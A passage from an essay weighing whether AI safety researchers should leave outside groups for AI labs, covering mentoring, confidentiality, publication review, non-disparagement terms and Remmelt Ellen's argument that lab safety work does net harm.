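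The most hopeful reply is that the field is training replacements. About 10% of MATS's pre-2025 alumni have co-founded safety organisations or start-ups, including Apollo Research, so training also adds new outside groups. But new fellows add more to numbers than to experience. They can't replace mentors, and a programme with 100 mentors depends on experienced people having time to teach. Many of those mentors work at labs, however, so a senior researcher who moves to one may still train new researchers.

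Before accepting a lab's offer, a researcher could ask what she could do there that she can't do in her current group. According to Transformer, some lab employees say they have little more access to models than academics do. If a short visit as a partial insider would be enough, her group would lose much less than if she resigned.

### What movers may disclose

Patents require disclosure, so in the patent studies, the company an inventor left could always read her later patents. But a lab can keep a safety method secret indefinitely, so those studies probably overstate how much knowledge an outside group would get back after losing a researcher to a lab.

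Confidentiality agreements cover private conversations as well as papers, so researchers can't easily tell friends what they can't publish. Engineers in Silicon Valley nevertheless used to trade technical advice with former colleagues at rival companies, according to several studies cited by Corredoira and Rosenkopf. AI researchers may do the same, but a system of knowledge transfer shouldn't rely on people breaking their contracts.

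Publication review can further limit what lab researchers share with outside groups, and can discourage some projects from the start. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for publishing claims about how good AI would be than for publishing claims about its drawbacks. If so, the results most useful to outside safety researchers would be among the hardest to publish. This is one former employee's account of one company. Hilton, who also worked at OpenAI, felt fairly well insulated from commercial pressure there but suspects that this would be harder now.

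Restrictions on what researchers can say can outlast the job. In 2024 OpenAI stopped asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Ordinary confidentiality still applies to people who leave any lab. Suppose a researcher knows from her time at a lab that a promising way of detecting deception fails on large models, and she joins a non-profit that is about to spend a year on it. She may be unable to explain why she thinks this is a bad idea, and can only decline to work on it and hope her colleagues infer that she has doubts.

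The lab loses little by letting her speak in a case like this, since a failed safety method has hardly any commercial value. The best time for recruits to ask for such an exception is before they sign. They could list the projects they bring with them and ask for the right to keep publishing on those, and to report negative results on older models after a fixed delay. A lab could reasonably exclude anything that would help someone evade its safeguards.

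### Whose priorities a recruit serves

Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that researchers who join a lab do more harm than good. Managers can reassign them to work they didn't agree to do, and they may lose their jobs if they refuse. Long hours among well-paid colleagues can gradually change what they think is safe. Their techniques may make products easier to sell. A visible safety team also helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians, whatever the team achieves.

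A few careers fit part of this description. When MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024, three who had completed the programme said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them were at Anthropic. One was on the pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model, and the other worked on both alignment and pretraining. Both may have thought they could make models safer by doing this work, so their answers don't show that the lab changed their minds. Three alumni is also a small number, but a survey like this could miss most of the drift, because researchers whose work gradually shifts towards a product might still describe it as safety research.

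The careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied to Ellen that a job at a lab, even one outside safety, can be the best step for some people. Another commenter argued that if a safety-minded person turns down the job, someone less skilled and less concerned will take it. The commenter also argued that beliefs spread within an organisation, so a company where some people keep warning of danger will end up more careful than one where nobody does. Colleagues, they added, may listen more readily to a worried engineer than to someone hired to raise concerns.

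The argument about replacements is weaker than it looks. If the next candidate would do the job almost as well, a safety researcher who accepts it adds little, and her old group still loses her. If she is much better than the next candidate, the lab gains more, but its reputation also gains more, which strengthens Ellen's objection about reassuring politicians. Her move should be judged by whether she can change a decision that the next candidate could not, and this depends more on the post than on the company. For example, a researcher who can delay a release has more to offer from inside than one who writes papers that the release team never reads.

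Ellen's objections are strongest for a recruit whose manager is responsible for a product and can reassign her at will. Before accepting the job, the recruit can check for this by asking who would set her projects, what happened to the last person who objected to a launch, and which of the safety team's methods another team now uses. Her current outside group also has reason to want these answers, and could offer to keep her post open for a year in case they turn out to be wrong.
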